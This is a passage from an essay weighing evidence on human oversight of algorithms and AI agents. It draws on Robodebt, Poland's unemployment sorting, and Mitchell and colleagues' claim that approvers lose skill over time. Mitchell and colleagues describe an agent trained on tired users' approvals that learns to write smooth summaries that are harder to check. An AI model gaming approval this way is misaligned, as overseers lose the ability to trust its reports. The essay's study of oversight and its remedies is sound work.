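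Ben Green studied 41 policies for overseeing government algorithms and concluded that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them. He argues from this that requiring a human can make flawed algorithms seem acceptable. The EDPS gives an example from Australia, where a scheme called Robodebt sent automated demands to people on welfare between 2016 and 2019. Staff were formally responsible for reviewing the notices, but many processed them without proper review because managers had set targets for volume.

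Green would require an agency that wants to use an algorithm to show first that an algorithm is suitable for the decision and that the proposed human oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review the evidence and decide whether to allow the system. This would move the burden of proof from the overseer, who currently has to notice that something is wrong, to the agency.

The proposal would delay useful systems until they were tested, and an agency that picks its own evaluators could get biased results, as Gujarat's plants did from their auditors. Public review also can't stop a secret programme, so it would do little about a minister who hides his searches. But it would have let people question Robodebt's reviews before anyone received a demand for payment.

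Mitchell and colleagues argue that people get worse at overseeing AI agents over time, because approving an agent's plans all day gives them less practice at the work and leads them to pay less attention to each request. They also describe a possible feedback loop. If a company trains its agent on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, the agent will learn to write smooth summaries, which are even harder to check.

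Mitchell and colleagues' evidence is uneven. Some of it consists of developers' own reports that reviewing agents is dull, and much of the rest concerns people who use AI to do their work rather than people who oversee it. The Norwegian colonoscopy trial found no clear loss of skill. Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for a user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as it works. They add that agents are changing faster than people can adjust.

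They don't conclude that people should stop overseeing agents. They propose many of the remedies described above, including recording one's own view first, planting errors, and keeping approval away from anyone who benefits from it. They also suggest regular work without AI, rotation between tasks, and a break or retraining for anyone who misses a planted error. They haven't tested these remedies together on people who oversee agents.

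Defenders of human oversight agree with much of this but blame the design of the job. Gaube and colleagues argue that a person checking single outputs should be only one layer of oversight. In a hospital, a radiologist might correct an individual report, developers might monitor thousands of cases to see whether the software is getting worse, and a compliance officer might order retraining. On this view, most of the notorious failures occurred because an organisation left all oversight to the person checking single outputs. For instance, when Poland used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into categories, staff could override it, but the EDPS reports that they had too much work and too little training, and that some managers discouraged or forbade overrides.

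This reply explains Poland and Robodebt well, since nobody there had a fair chance to do the job. It explains less about the Greek teachers, who had the right answers in front of them and still only partly corrected an unfair mark. Defenders could also make it impossible to refute by blaming every failure on bad design after the fact. A hospital can avoid that by stating the catch rate and false override rate it expects before it adds a second reader or a new screen, and then planting enough errors to test those expectations.
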